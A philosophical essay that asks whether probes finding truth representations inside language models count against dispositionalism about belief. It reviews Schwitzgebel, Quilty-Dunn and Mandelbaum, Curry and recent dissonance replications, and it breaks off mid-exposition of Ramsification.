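# Do internal truth representations in language models undermine dispositionalism about belief?

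## The two theories of belief and the argument from truth probes

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude people have whenever they take something to be true. Most beliefs in this sense are ordinary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. A belief relates a believer to a proposition, which is what a declarative sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Philosophers disagree about what this relation is. Dispositionalists hold that believing something is being disposed to act, think and (on some versions) feel as someone who believes it would. Representationalists hold that it is having an inner representation with that content that plays the right role in the mind.

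For most of its history this dispute was about people, with animals and imaginary aliens as test cases. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, provide a different kind of evidence. Researchers can record everything a model computes while it processes a sentence, and they can often tell from that record alone whether the sentence is true. A representationalist may see this as finding beliefs inside the model, whereas dispositionalists have said that we don't need to look inside a system to find out what it believes.

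### Beer in the fridge

Eric Schwitzgebel, a leading dispositionalist, compares the two theories in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) using the belief that there is beer in the fridge. On his account, someone who believes this will go to the fridge when they want a beer, will be surprised to find none, and is ready to conclude that there is beer in the house. Having the belief is nothing more than having this pattern of dispositions. Each disposition holds only other things being equal, so a person who lies about the beer to keep it from a thirsty flatmate still believes it is there.

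Dispositionalists differ over which dispositions count. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call a version of dispositionalism "narrow" if it includes only dispositions to behave and to enter other mental states, and "wide" if it also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as the felt surprise at the empty shelf. Schwitzgebel's version is wide. The distinction makes little difference for people, who have both kinds of disposition, but it matters a good deal for machines.

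On the representationalist account, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge has a representation with that content stored in memory. When asked about beer, they retrieve it, do a little processing and say yes. Someone who merely hopes there is beer in the fridge has a representation with the same content, so what makes one a belief and the other a hope is how the mind uses it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, leave it to cognitive science to discover what that use is. On their view, called psychofunctionalism, the relation that makes a representation a belief is the one that figures in the laws by which people acquire, store and change beliefs. They mean "store" literally, in the sense in which any computational system stores representations.

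On both theories, a person's behavior is evidence of what they believe, but the theories differ on what having a belief consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution who comes to Earth and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. Suppose he has all the dispositions of an ordinary American who believes that a field goal is worth three points. A dispositionalist would conclude that Rudolfo believes it too. A representationalist would count his dispositions as strong evidence of the belief, but would have to say he never had it if he turned out to lack the right sort of inner representations.

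### Paris is the capital of France

A language model can be assessed in the same way as Rudolfo. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, lists what a dispositionalist should look for in a model that might believe that Paris is the capital of France. The model should consistently give that answer when asked, and rely on the fact when something else depends on it, such as a user's request for a hotel in the French capital. It should rarely deny the proposition or profess ignorance of it, and this pattern should be fairly stable unless new evidence turns up. Because his own theory also counts conscious experience as part of the profile of belief, and a model may well lack experience, he calls a state that meets these conditions belief*, meaning belief without any requirement of experience. On his theory, a system with belief* but no experience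 would be an in-between case of a believer, because it fits only part of the profile.

Schwitzgebel tested models in March 2025 and thought they met the conditions for believing common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but not for belief in general. When asked which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron and, a few lines later, cobalt. More recent evidence makes his verdict look dated. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested a range of models on screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting social science experiments. Each domain had 500 cases, and the models answered 16 differently framed questions about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder used a model's answers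 to some of the questions to infer its degree of belief about each case, then used that number to predict its remaining answers. For highly capable models the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time; for weaker models they did much worse. The questions called for judgements under uncertainty, not knowledge of settled facts, so the result does not test Schwitzgebel's list directly. It does show, without any examination of the models' internals, that the best models' behaviour is consistent in much the way a believer's would be.

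A representationalist has to look inside the model, because on this view it believes that Paris is the capital of France only if it contains a representation of that fact and uses it in producing its answers. This is easy to check in some AI systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss "language agents", programs that wrap a language model in extra software and keep a running file of observations and goals in plain English. A sentence in that file has a meaning and directly affects what the agent does next, so they conclude that such agents have beliefs on a representationalist view as well as on a narrow dispositionalist one. A language model on its own has no such file, so any representation of the fact about Paris must be somewhere among the numbers it computes with.

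### Weights, activations and probes

Those numbers come in two kinds, and much of the later argument depends on the distinction. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann 2023) describes the process step by step. The text is first split into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every token's vector from its current value and the vectors of the tokens before it. In "The capital of France is", the vector for "is" can include information from "capital" and "France", but the vector for "capital" can't include any from "France", which comes later. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token, and "Paris" should get a high one.

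The weights are the numbers that fix how each layer does its recomputing. Training sets them. The model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and after each prediction the training procedure nudges the weights so that the token that really came next would have been more probable. Further training then makes the model conversational. After that the weights stay put, and they are the same whether the model is discussing France or football. The activations are the vectors that the layers produce along the way, and the model computes them afresh for each text. In symbols, the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ is

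$$h_{\ell,t} = f_\ell(x_1, \dots, x_t;\ \theta)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_t$ are the tokens so far and $\theta$ stands for the weights. A new prompt changes the $x$'s and therefore $h$, and leaves $\theta$ alone.

A probe is a separate, simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a sentence is true. It has no access to the text itself, so its correct predictions must come from the activations.

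The difference between weights and activations roughly matches an old distinction between standing and occurrent beliefs. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and this is a standing belief. The belief is occurrent when they are actually thinking it. Philosophers often call standing beliefs "dispositional", which is misleading here because representationalists accept them too and explain them as stored representations. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, places a neural network's occurrent attitudes in its activations. A model that is processing a soup recipe may have no activations that concern Paris, so if it has a standing belief about Paris at that moment, the belief must lie in the weights or in the model's readiness to respond. Truth probes read activations, so they directly provide evidence about something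 like occurrent judgement, and inferring a stored belief from that evidence takes a further step.

### The argument

The case against dispositionalism that one might build on these findings has four premises.

1. Models have internal states that represent whether a proposition is true.
2. These states cause belief-like behaviour.
3. They are the kind of state that representationalists identify with belief.
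4. If such states explain the behaviour, then believing consists in having them, and not in the dispositions.

Therefore dispositionalism is false of models.

The argument's steps come from different writers, and some who supply one step would not accept the next. Support for premise 1 began with two 2023 studies, by Azaria and Mitchell and by Burns and colleagues. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that both groups, using different probing methods, found they could decode a sentence's truth or falsity from a model's activations. Azaria and Mitchell described their project as extracting the model's "internal belief". But for the premise to support the argument, "represent" has to mean more than "correlate with". Williams and colleagues favour defining a representation as an inner component whose function is to carry information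 about something outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. A probe's success shows that the information is there, but not whether carrying it is the component's function.

Premise 2 rests on steering, in which researchers alter a model's activations along a chosen direction and see how this affects its output. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, report that steering along the directions their probes found reliably changes what models do next. They take their results to support the view that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief. By contrast, Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think methods that map inner directions onto beliefs and desires are too fragile to work, and want to base the interpretation of models on behaviour instead.

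The closest source for premise 3 is Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They describe an internal representation of truth as a mechanism by which a model tags a sentence as true or false, or marks it with some level of confidence, and then uses the tag in working out what to output. If researchers find one, they write, "then it makes sense to attribute beliefs to LLMs". The tag appeals to a representationalist because it looks like what separates believing there is beer in the fridge from hoping so. But Herrmann and Levinstein don't draw the argument's conclusion. They recommend looking for beliefs inside models because behavioural evidence about models is thin and access to their internals is excellent, and this recommendation doesn't commit them to a view of what beliefs are. They also say outright that many accounts of belief do not require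 inner representations of truth.

The conclusion against dispositionalism therefore depends almost entirely on premise 4. Someone could accept the first three premises and remain a dispositionalist by treating the inner states as whatever produces the dispositions. Glass is fragile because of its molecular structure, which philosophers call the categorical base of the fragility, but fragility is still a disposition. To block this reply, a representationalist needs a reason to identify belief with the base. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think cognitive science provides one for people. They argue that inner representations explain psychological findings that dispositions cannot.

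Psychofunctionalists argue hardest for something like premise 4, but they also have the most reason to hesitate over premise 3. If the laws of human psychology determine what counts as a belief, a language model may not have beliefs, however good its truth representations are. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make this point about language agents, whose internal make-up differs so much from a human's that a psychofunctionalist may refuse to grant them beliefs. A representationalist with a looser notion of the belief role avoids this difficulty, but needs some other support for premise 4.

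### Three things "undermine" could mean

Truth probes would threaten dispositionalism most if they refuted its claim about what belief is. Schwitzgebel means that claim to cover aliens and machines as well as people, so a clear counterexample in a language model would damage the whole theory, not just its application to models. But he also allows that a believer's dispositions might rest on a stored representation, and holds that the dispositions would still be what makes the person a believer. Finding such a representation is therefore consistent with his theory. A refutation would have to show that when a system has one without the other, the representation determines whether it has the belief.

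Besides his dispositionalist account of belief, Schwitzgebel makes an empirical guess that the mind's architecture is too messy for anything like a stored "there's beer in the fridge". Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, accuses representationalists of "reifying a cartoon sketch of the mind". When he explained the guess in 2022, he compared the mind to the "complex, almost uninterpretable" insides of deep learning systems. The probing results bear directly on that comparison, since they suggest that at least one belief-relevant property is fairly easy to read from a model's internal states. It is less clear how much they count against the guess as a whole. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, explains that the representationalism he opposes requires particular contents that are either present or absent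 and whose retrieval produces particular actions. A general marker of truth does not meet that requirement. And even if his guess is wrong about language models, it could still be right about brains, and he could keep his account of what belief is in both.

Finally, the findings might give people a practical reason to use the word "belief" for the inner state. Lie detection is one of the main purposes Herrmann and Levinstein have in mind, and anyone trying to detect when a model outputs a statement it internally marks as false needs a name for the state that the statement conflicts with. Schwitzgebel also treats the choice of word as a practical matter, but he thinks the practical considerations favour his side, because people mostly want to know how others will act, feel and reason. In a 2022 reply to a reader, however, he conceded that if Mandelbaum's picture of the architecture proved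 exactly right, there would be stronger scientific reasons to use "belief" the representationalist's way, and his own argument about the word would be weaker, though perhaps not destroyed.

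## Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's case for beliefs as inner representations

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend representationalism against Schwitzgebel's objection that it is too crude to fit real believers. They then argue against dispositionalism, using experiments and everyday facts about belief. If they are right that representations explain this evidence and dispositions can't, premise 4 of the argument about language models has the support it needs, at least for humans. Much depends on what they mean by storing a representation, and their account is more complicated than the usual one.

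### The belief box

Representationalists often say that believing something is having a sentence with that content in one's "belief box". The philosopher Stephen Schiffer introduced the phrase in 1981, and Jerry Fodor, who argued that people think in an inner language, did most to develop it. The phrase suggests a single container in the mind, with every sentence either inside or outside it. Schwitzgebel finds that picture hard to accept. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do too, but they think the metaphor captures how a belief and a hope can share an inner sentence. On their reading, the "boxes" stand for the different relations a person can have to that sentence, not for places where the mind stores it. Where the mind keeps its sentences, and in how many places, is a further question for psychologists.

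Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum still take storage literally, and they support this by comparing belief with semantic memory, the memory for general facts. They see no difference between having the fact that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey stored in memory and believing it, so they conclude that anyone who takes memory storage literally should take belief storage literally too.

### Inconsistent believers

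Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the mind keeps beliefs in several separate stores, a view called fragmentation. A process that reaches a belief in one store may not reach beliefs in the others, so inconsistent beliefs can go uncorrected. The philosopher David Lewis, for example, once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a certain railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. Each belief could guide him on some occasions, and for a while he didn't notice that they couldn't all be true.

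Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use fragmentation to explain cases in which a person neither clearly believes something nor clearly fails to. Schwitzgebel describes a person who sincerely says that white people are not superior to black people but whose behaviour shows a racial bias, and he calls this in-between believing. They say that the person has both beliefs, in different fragments. The egalitarian belief guides speech and conscious planning, while the racist one guides low-level behaviour such as crossing the street to avoid someone. On their view, a mother who insists that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but gets suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes, also believes both that he does and that he doesn't.

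Other cases depend on the difference between storing a belief and having access to it. A driver receives an email saying that a bridge is out, heads for the bridge anyway, and remembers the email only when near the bridge. On this account, the driver had the belief all along and failed to retrieve it in time. Someone who slowly forgets an old acquaintance's name may at first recall it at will, then only recognise it when someone else says it, and finally lose it altogether. It is hard to say when the belief disappears, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute this to the case being described in too little detail. Access comes in degrees, because a representation can be available to many mental systems or only a few, and can be quick or slow to retrieve. Testing when the person can still recall or recognise the name would help show whether the representation is gone or only hard to retrieve.

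Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat trivial beliefs similarly. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than 127, and so on without end. They reply that people store some of these and infer the others when the question comes up, and that people literally believe only what they have stored. Since inference takes time, people should be faster to confirm that there are eight planets than that there are fewer than 127. They admit that speed alone won't settle every case, since retrieving the password for a long-neglected website may well take longer than working out that the universe contains more atoms than there have been presidents called Bush.

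This makes representationalism flexible, perhaps too flexible. If a theorist can always add another fragment or blame a failure of access, hardly any mixture of behaviour will count against the theory unless independent evidence shows where the fragments are. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite studies suggesting that people do hold contradictory beliefs, but for the cases above they mostly propose experiments without reporting any. Fragmentation doesn't favour representations by itself, either, since Lewis and Robert Stalnaker both accepted it and were dispositionalists. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum complain that philosophers who accept fragments but reject storage have nothing to divide up, and so only restate the fact that people are inconsistent. This complaint is fair if an explanation has to name a mechanism.

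### How a belief could cause an action

When someone goes to the fridge because they believe there is beer in it, the belief presumably causes the trip. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum doubt that a disposition could cause it. Fragility alone doesn't break a glass; something also has to hit it. Similarly, a disposition to go to the fridge has no effect until a mental event triggers it, and the activation of a mental representation would be such an event.

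A dispositionalist could reply that the disposition's categorical base does the causing, as the molecular structure of the glass does. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum then ask what the base of a belief is. If it is neural, they see no hope of finding one kind of brain state shared by everyone with a given belief, so the base would be an enormous disjunction of different neural patterns. Such a disjunction is unprojectible, meaning that what is true of some of its members gives no reason to expect the same of the rest. That would leave unexplained why people with the same belief behave so similarly. The alternative is a psychological base, and the natural candidates are mental representations. But if representations cause what beliefs are supposed to cause, it is unclear what remains of dispositionalism.

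Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue that Schwitzgebel cannot escape their objection by denying that beliefs cause anything. He accepts that people use beliefs as premises, and they argue that inference is a causal process in which believing that P and that if P then Q causes someone to believe that Q.

The neural half of the dilemma seems to prove too much, since different brains presumably also realise the same mental representation in different ways. If this doesn't stop representations from having reliable effects, it is hard to see why it should stop dispositions from having them. Glass, biscuits and icicles have little in common physically, but they are all fragile and predictably break when dropped on a stone floor.

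Another criticism concerns the way in which a theory of belief has to make beliefs causes. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, distinguishes producing an effect from being something the effect depends on. When a stone breaks a window, the impact produces the break, but the break also depends on the glass being brittle, because it wouldn't have happened otherwise. Gilbert Ryle, the most influential dispositionalist of the last century, thought that explaining an action by a belief was like explaining the break by the brittleness. Most philosophers now think that beliefs produce actions, and Curry lists Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum among those who rely on intuition for this. He reviews the psychology of how people explain one another's behaviour and finds no evidence that they have production in mind. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, for example, an outcome depended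 on two people who had both acted intentionally. Participants rated the two as causes to much the same degree, even though one had no direct physical link to the outcome.

Curry studies what ordinary people take beliefs to be, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give that little weight. They concede that any serious representationalism "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription", and they want to settle the question with cognitive science. So Curry's evidence doesn't show that beliefs aren't inner producers of behaviour, but it does remove one reason for requiring that they be. If a theory only has to accommodate the fact that the person wouldn't have gone to the fridge without the belief, dispositions are enough. As Curry points out, even Donald Davidson, whose 1963 article persuaded most philosophers that beliefs are inner causes, held that beliefs themselves are dispositions. For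 Davidson, an associated event, such as noticing or remembering something, produces the action. To show that beliefs themselves must produce behaviour, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum need findings about belief that can't be explained otherwise.

### Sorting cards

The simplest finding they cite comes from a 1956 book by the psychologist Jerome Bruner and his colleagues. People asked to make a pile of the spades and clubs in a deck of cards are much faster, and make fewer mistakes, than people asked to make a pile of the non-diamonds and non-hearts, even though both piles contain the same cards.

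Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum trace the difference to the form of people's beliefs about their task. Someone looking for spades and clubs recognises a spade, matches it to the instruction and puts the card on the pile. Someone looking for non-diamonds and non-hearts probably also recognises a spade, but then has to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before it fits the instruction. The extra step comes from the negations in the representation. People also apply concepts joined by "and" faster than concepts joined by "or", so negation isn't the only thing that matters.

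They argue that a disposition has no such structure. If the spades and clubs are the same cards as the non-diamonds and non-hearts, the disposition to sort them should be the same under either description. A dispositionalist could say that one belief is a disposition to sort quickly and the other to sort slowly, but this would only restate the result without explaining it.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum underestimate what dispositionalists can explain. Schwitzgebel's profile for a belief includes dispositions to think and reason as well as dispositions to move cards. Someone who takes the task to be finding non-diamonds and non-hearts is disposed to repeat the instruction in those words, and to ask of each card whether it is a diamond and then whether it is a heart. Someone looking for spades and clubs isn't disposed to do this, so the two beliefs have different profiles. The first person sorts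 more slowly because their chain of thought is longer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum largely set these "cognitive" dispositions aside because, for Schwitzgebel, the mental states they lead to are themselves further dispositions to act and feel.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can still ask why anyone goes through the longer chain of thought, and a representation with negations in it would explain this well. But a dispositionalist may agree that representations explain the dispositions, so the sorting experiment doesn't show that the belief is the representation.

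### Superman, Clark Kent and the weather

Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly and doesn't believe that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. Philosophers call belief opaque because replacing one name with another for the same thing can turn a true report of someone's belief into a false one. On a representationalist view, Lois has two representations of one man and doesn't know they refer to the same person. A dispositionalist can describe how differently she treats Superman and Clark Kent, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum regard those differences as a consequence of opacity, not an explanation of it. They make the same complaint about Schwitzgebel's suggestion that people in her position are in-between believers.

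Dispositions to reason help here as well. Lois is ready to conclude that someone in the building can fly when she hears that Superman is there, but not when she hears that Clark Kent is. This difference is enough to tell the two beliefs apart, which is what an account of the nature of belief has to do. It doesn't explain how she came to have one disposition without the other, whereas a pair of unconnected representations does. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have the better explanation in this case, though both sides can state the fact being explained.

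Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also point out that beliefs are true or false. Representations can be accurate or inaccurate, but it is unclear what it would mean to call a disposition true. Curry outlines an answer on Ryle's behalf. The dispositions that make up a belief belong together because they all make sense for someone who takes the world to be a certain way, and a follower of Ryle can add that the belief is true if the world is that way. Robert Matthews similarly proposes that we use propositions to measure people's states when we report their beliefs, much as we use numbers to measure temperature. A person's state would then no more contain a proposition than a hot stove contains a number. Curry admits that this is only a sketch, but he doesn't think anyone has a satisfactory naturalistic theory of what gives a belief its content, so representationalists can't claim much of an advantage.

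Finally, shared representations would explain how people can believe, doubt or hope the same thing, such as that it will rain. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add that people can apparently believe anything they can say and say anything they can believe, as one would expect if thoughts have parts the way sentences do. They grant that dispositionalism is consistent with these facts but say it doesn't explain them.

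The difficulty goes deeper than Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest, because dispositionalists must first explain what determines which of a person's countless dispositions make up the belief that it will rain. *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism* (Curry 2023) concludes that a dispositionalist who traces them all to a single inner state has become a psychofunctionalist. Curry thinks the only other workable answer is that the dispositions match a model people use to interpret one another, which describes how someone would act, think and feel if they took it that rain was coming. A dispositionalist could then say that believing and hoping share a content because people describe both by reference to the same possible situation. It would follow that there would be no beliefs in a world without interpreters. Curry accepts this consequence, but Krzysztof Poslajko, whom he is answering, thinks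 dispositionalists can avoid it.

### Priming and unconscious inference

In a 1971 study, people had to decide whether strings of letters, such as "bread" and "drabe", were words. Reading "doctor" helped them recognise "nurse" faster, but not an unrelated word such as "tree". Psychologists call this semantic priming, and it is among the most reliable effects in their field. One plausible explanation is that the mind stores concepts in a network, so that activating one partly activates its neighbours. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that these same concepts combine to form whole thoughts, which would also explain why people who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can generally think that the mouse sees the tiger. They ask what the parts of a disposition could be, and how those parts could combine.

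The other experiment is closer to belief. Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2012) showed people sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then flashed a 3 too briefly for them to notice it. This made people quicker to respond to an 8. Flashing an 8 didn't speed up responses to a 3. These results fit the logic, because "if P then Q" and P entail Q, while "if P then Q" and Q don't entail P. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the mind draws the inference automatically, by a rule that depends on the form of the representations and not on what they are about. They think availability for this kind of inference is as central to belief as anything is, so they don't think a dispositionalist can dismiss the representations involved as mere background machinery.

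Priming supports their case less than the Reverberi result does. It is evidence for stored concepts, but a link between "doctor" and "nurse" isn't a belief about doctors or nurses, and a dispositionalist can accept a network of concepts without taking any view of what belief is. The Reverberi result involves something like a premise and a conclusion, and it rules out a simple two-way association between 3 and 8. But a one-way association might produce the same pattern. People who have learned the alphabet, for example, get from P to Q more easily than from Q to P, and they don't do it by logic. The participants may also have only kept the sentence in mind for the task, without believing it.

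### The laws of belief

The arguments so far are meant to establish that beliefs involve representations, but not what makes a representation a belief rather than a hope. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are psychofunctionalists, so they leave that question to the laws of cognitive science. Other functionalists take the role of belief from platitudes, such as that people who want beer and believe there is some in the fridge will tend to go to the fridge. Psychofunctionalism dates from the 1970s, but for a long time its supporters had little to offer beyond that same platitude. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute this to a historical accident. Fodor and Ned Block, the philosophers most associated with the view, were close to cognitive psychology and overlooked social psychology, which had been studying belief all along.

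Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely most on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger set out in 1957. On their account, people who meet evidence against something they believe feel bad, and they get rid of the feeling in whatever way is easiest, often irrationally and without knowing it. Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) had people spend a long time turning knobs, a task designed to be dull. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to lie to the next participant by saying it had been fun. Afterwards, those paid $1 said they liked the task more than those paid $20 did. If rewards made an activity more attractive, the $20 group should have liked it more.

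According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, everyone began by believing that the task was boring, and nearly everyone also believes that they are a good person. People paid $20 had a decent excuse for lying, but those paid $1 didn't, and the thought of having lied without a good reason clashed with their good opinion of themselves. They removed the clash by coming to believe that the task had been fun, in which case they hadn't lied. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum see the same mechanism in the mother who suspects her son of smoking marijuana. Schwitzgebel mentions in passing that she is harsh about a friend whose child smokes it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think dissonance theory predicts this harshness, because the subject of marijuana activates both of her conflicting beliefs and she relieves the discomfort by condemning someone else.

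They add several more laws. After choosing between two albums they had ranked about equally, people rate the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower, and the effect is larger in amnesiacs, who can't remember their original ranking. Merely thinking about a claim tends to strengthen belief in it. A claim that people rejected because of its source can gain strength as they lose track of where it came from. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't see why a disposition that nobody exercises would grow stronger.

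That last point is weak, since a rubber band grows more brittle in a drawer without ever snapping. The larger argument from dissonance also has a problem, because the claim that people who believe P feel discomfort on meeting evidence against P, and tend to remove that discomfort in the easiest way, itself describes what believers are disposed to feel and do. The everyday idea of a believer may not include this pattern, because it is surprising, but a dispositionalist can add it. A dispositionalist can't, however, adopt Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation, in which two particular inner states conflict and one of them gives way.

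### How the dissonance findings have fared

Some of this evidence looks weaker than it did when Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum wrote. The experiment with the knobs is an example of "induced compliance", in which people act against their own attitudes. Most later versions vary freedom of choice instead of pay, on the theory that people who know they could have refused have less of an excuse. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) reported the largest such experiment yet, with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Students wrote arguments for an unpopular change at their university, in most places higher tuition fees. The researchers reminded one group that they were free to refuse and simply told another to write. A third group had the same freedom as the first but wrote about something neutral.

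Students who heard the reminder felt much freer to refuse, but it had no effect on their attitudes. Their average support for the change was 2.60 on a nine-point scale, against 2.66 among those who received plain instructions. Students who wrote about the neutral subject averaged 2.14, so writing the arguments did make a small difference. The 1983 experiment on which this one was modeled had reported a very large effect of choice, with ten people in each group.

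The students who had argued against their own view also reported more discomfort and inner conflict than the neutral group, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those who had written freely, the ones who felt worst ended up less favourable to the proposal. If discomfort drives people to change their minds, they should have ended up more favourable, although those who hated the proposal most might well both feel worse and move less. Vaidis and colleagues also can't rule out that students who spent five minutes thinking up arguments for higher fees found some of them persuasive.

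The replicators don't claim to have refuted dissonance theory. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply to critics who noticed that even the low-choice group, the students given plain instructions, felt moderately free to refuse and so might have experienced dissonance too. In response, they cite nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group felt even freer and the researchers still reported support for the theory. They also list about a hundred earlier induced-compliance studies, most of which had fewer than 25 people per condition and none of which was preregistered.

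Nobody in the new experiment earned $1 or $20, so the 1959 result could still hold. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that result by saying that people change their beliefs when they lack a good excuse for what they did, and freedom to refuse should then have the same effect as low pay. The replication supports their claim that inconsistency is unpleasant much more than it supports their account of how people get rid of the unpleasantness.

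The evidence is weaker for another of their laws, that people who believe something extremely strongly will believe it even more after receiving evidence against it. They cite *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter about the followers of Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful. When neither came, according to the book, the group kept its beliefs and began to seek converts. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, uses newly unsealed archives to show that the group had been recruiting well before the date, and that afterwards Martin recanted and the group dissolved. The researchers had also interfered a good deal. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted to having "precipitated" the climax. Kelly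 also reviews later studies of Pentecostals, Baha'is and Jehovah's Witnesses whose prophecies failed, which generally didn't find the surge of conviction and recruiting that the book describes.

Psychofunctionalists are supposed to give up laws that turn out to be false. But losing dissonance is awkward for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum in particular, because it was their evidence about belief as such. Their most secure finding, semantic priming, is about concepts, which hopes and idle thoughts also contain.

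### From explanations to what belief is

If representations turn out to best explain how people sort, infer and change their minds, a dispositionalist could still say that they underlie belief rather than constitute it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer a principle meant to block this reply, and premise 4 needs something like it. They hold that, for anything within the scope of natural science, the right account of what it is comes from the entities that figure in successful explanations. On this principle, dispositionalists can accept representations in low-level processing that has little to do with belief, but they cannot accept that representations explain the core features of belief and still treat them as separate from belief. This is also why Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't regard the dispute as merely verbal.

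The principle works well for water. Water's chemical structure, H₂O, explains why it boils, freezes and dissolves salt, and nobody now says that water is only the pattern of boiling, freezing and dissolving. The principle works less well for being nutritious, to which Curry compares believing. Chemistry explains what a peach does for the person who eats it, but the chemicals in the peach count as nutrients only because of the digestive systems of those who eat peaches. Curry separates the beliefs that people attribute to one another in everyday life from the inner states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs. We might well learn from the principle what those inner states are, but we could learn from it what everyday beliefs are only if the two are the same thing, which dispositionalists deny.

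Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would answer that everyday talk of belief may be superficial even if belief itself is not. They argue similarly about personality. They allow that knowing Barack Obama is conscientious helps people understand and predict his behaviour, even though his conscientiousness isn't part of any mechanism that produces it. But they expect that a fuller theory might find inner structures behind such traits, and would then reduce the traits to them. A dispositionalist could welcome that discovery and still say that being conscientious is a matter of how someone tends to behave.

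## Schwitzgebel's replies to the representationalists

Schwitzgebel also compares beliefs with personality traits. In *Superficialism about Belief* (2020), he argues that anyone who robustly tends to enjoy parties, talk a lot and feel energised by meeting new people is an extravert, whatever produces those tendencies. The cause could be a switch in the head set to "E", a stored sentence to the effect that meeting people is good, or some mechanism nobody has thought of. Likewise, anyone who robustly acts, thinks and feels as if there were beer in the fridge believes that there is. He calls this view superficialism and regards its superficiality as a virtue.

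### Where the surface ends

A superficialist about some property holds that readily observed facts determine whether a thing has it, and that deeper facts don't. In Schwitzgebel's example, one superficialist about cats might count a robot as a cat if it looked and acted enough like one, while another might require a cat's internal organs but not its DNA. A superficialist about belief therefore has to say which facts count as superficial. Behaviourists count only outward behaviour. Schwitzgebel also counts conscious experiences and dispositions to reason, but not brain states or low-level mental architecture.

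Schwitzgebel means "determine" strictly. Suppose everyone who believed P had a certain stored representation and nobody else did. The representation would then perfectly indicate who believed P, but he would still say that their dispositions made them believers.

A stereotype determines which dispositions belong to a given belief. In *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2013) says the stereotype usually comes from folk psychology, the understanding of minds that people use in everyday dealings with each other. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, he also allows stereotypes constructed by scientists, so he can include surprising patterns such as the discomfort that dissonance theorists describe.

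Dispositions to reason raise a difficulty, and it is the one that led Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum to set them aside. A disposition to infer Q is a disposition to enter another mental state, the belief that Q. If that belief consists partly of dispositions to enter further mental states, the account may seem to go round in a circle. Schwitzgebel's answer is a technique called Ramsification, which he takes from David Lewis. Write down everything the theory claims about beliefs, intentions and other cognitive states as one long statement $T$. Then replace every name of a cognitive state with a variable, and keep only the terms for behaviour and experience:

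$$\exists x_1 \dots \exists x_n\; T(x_1, \dots, x_n;\ b_1, \dots, b_m;\ e_1, \dots, e_k)$$

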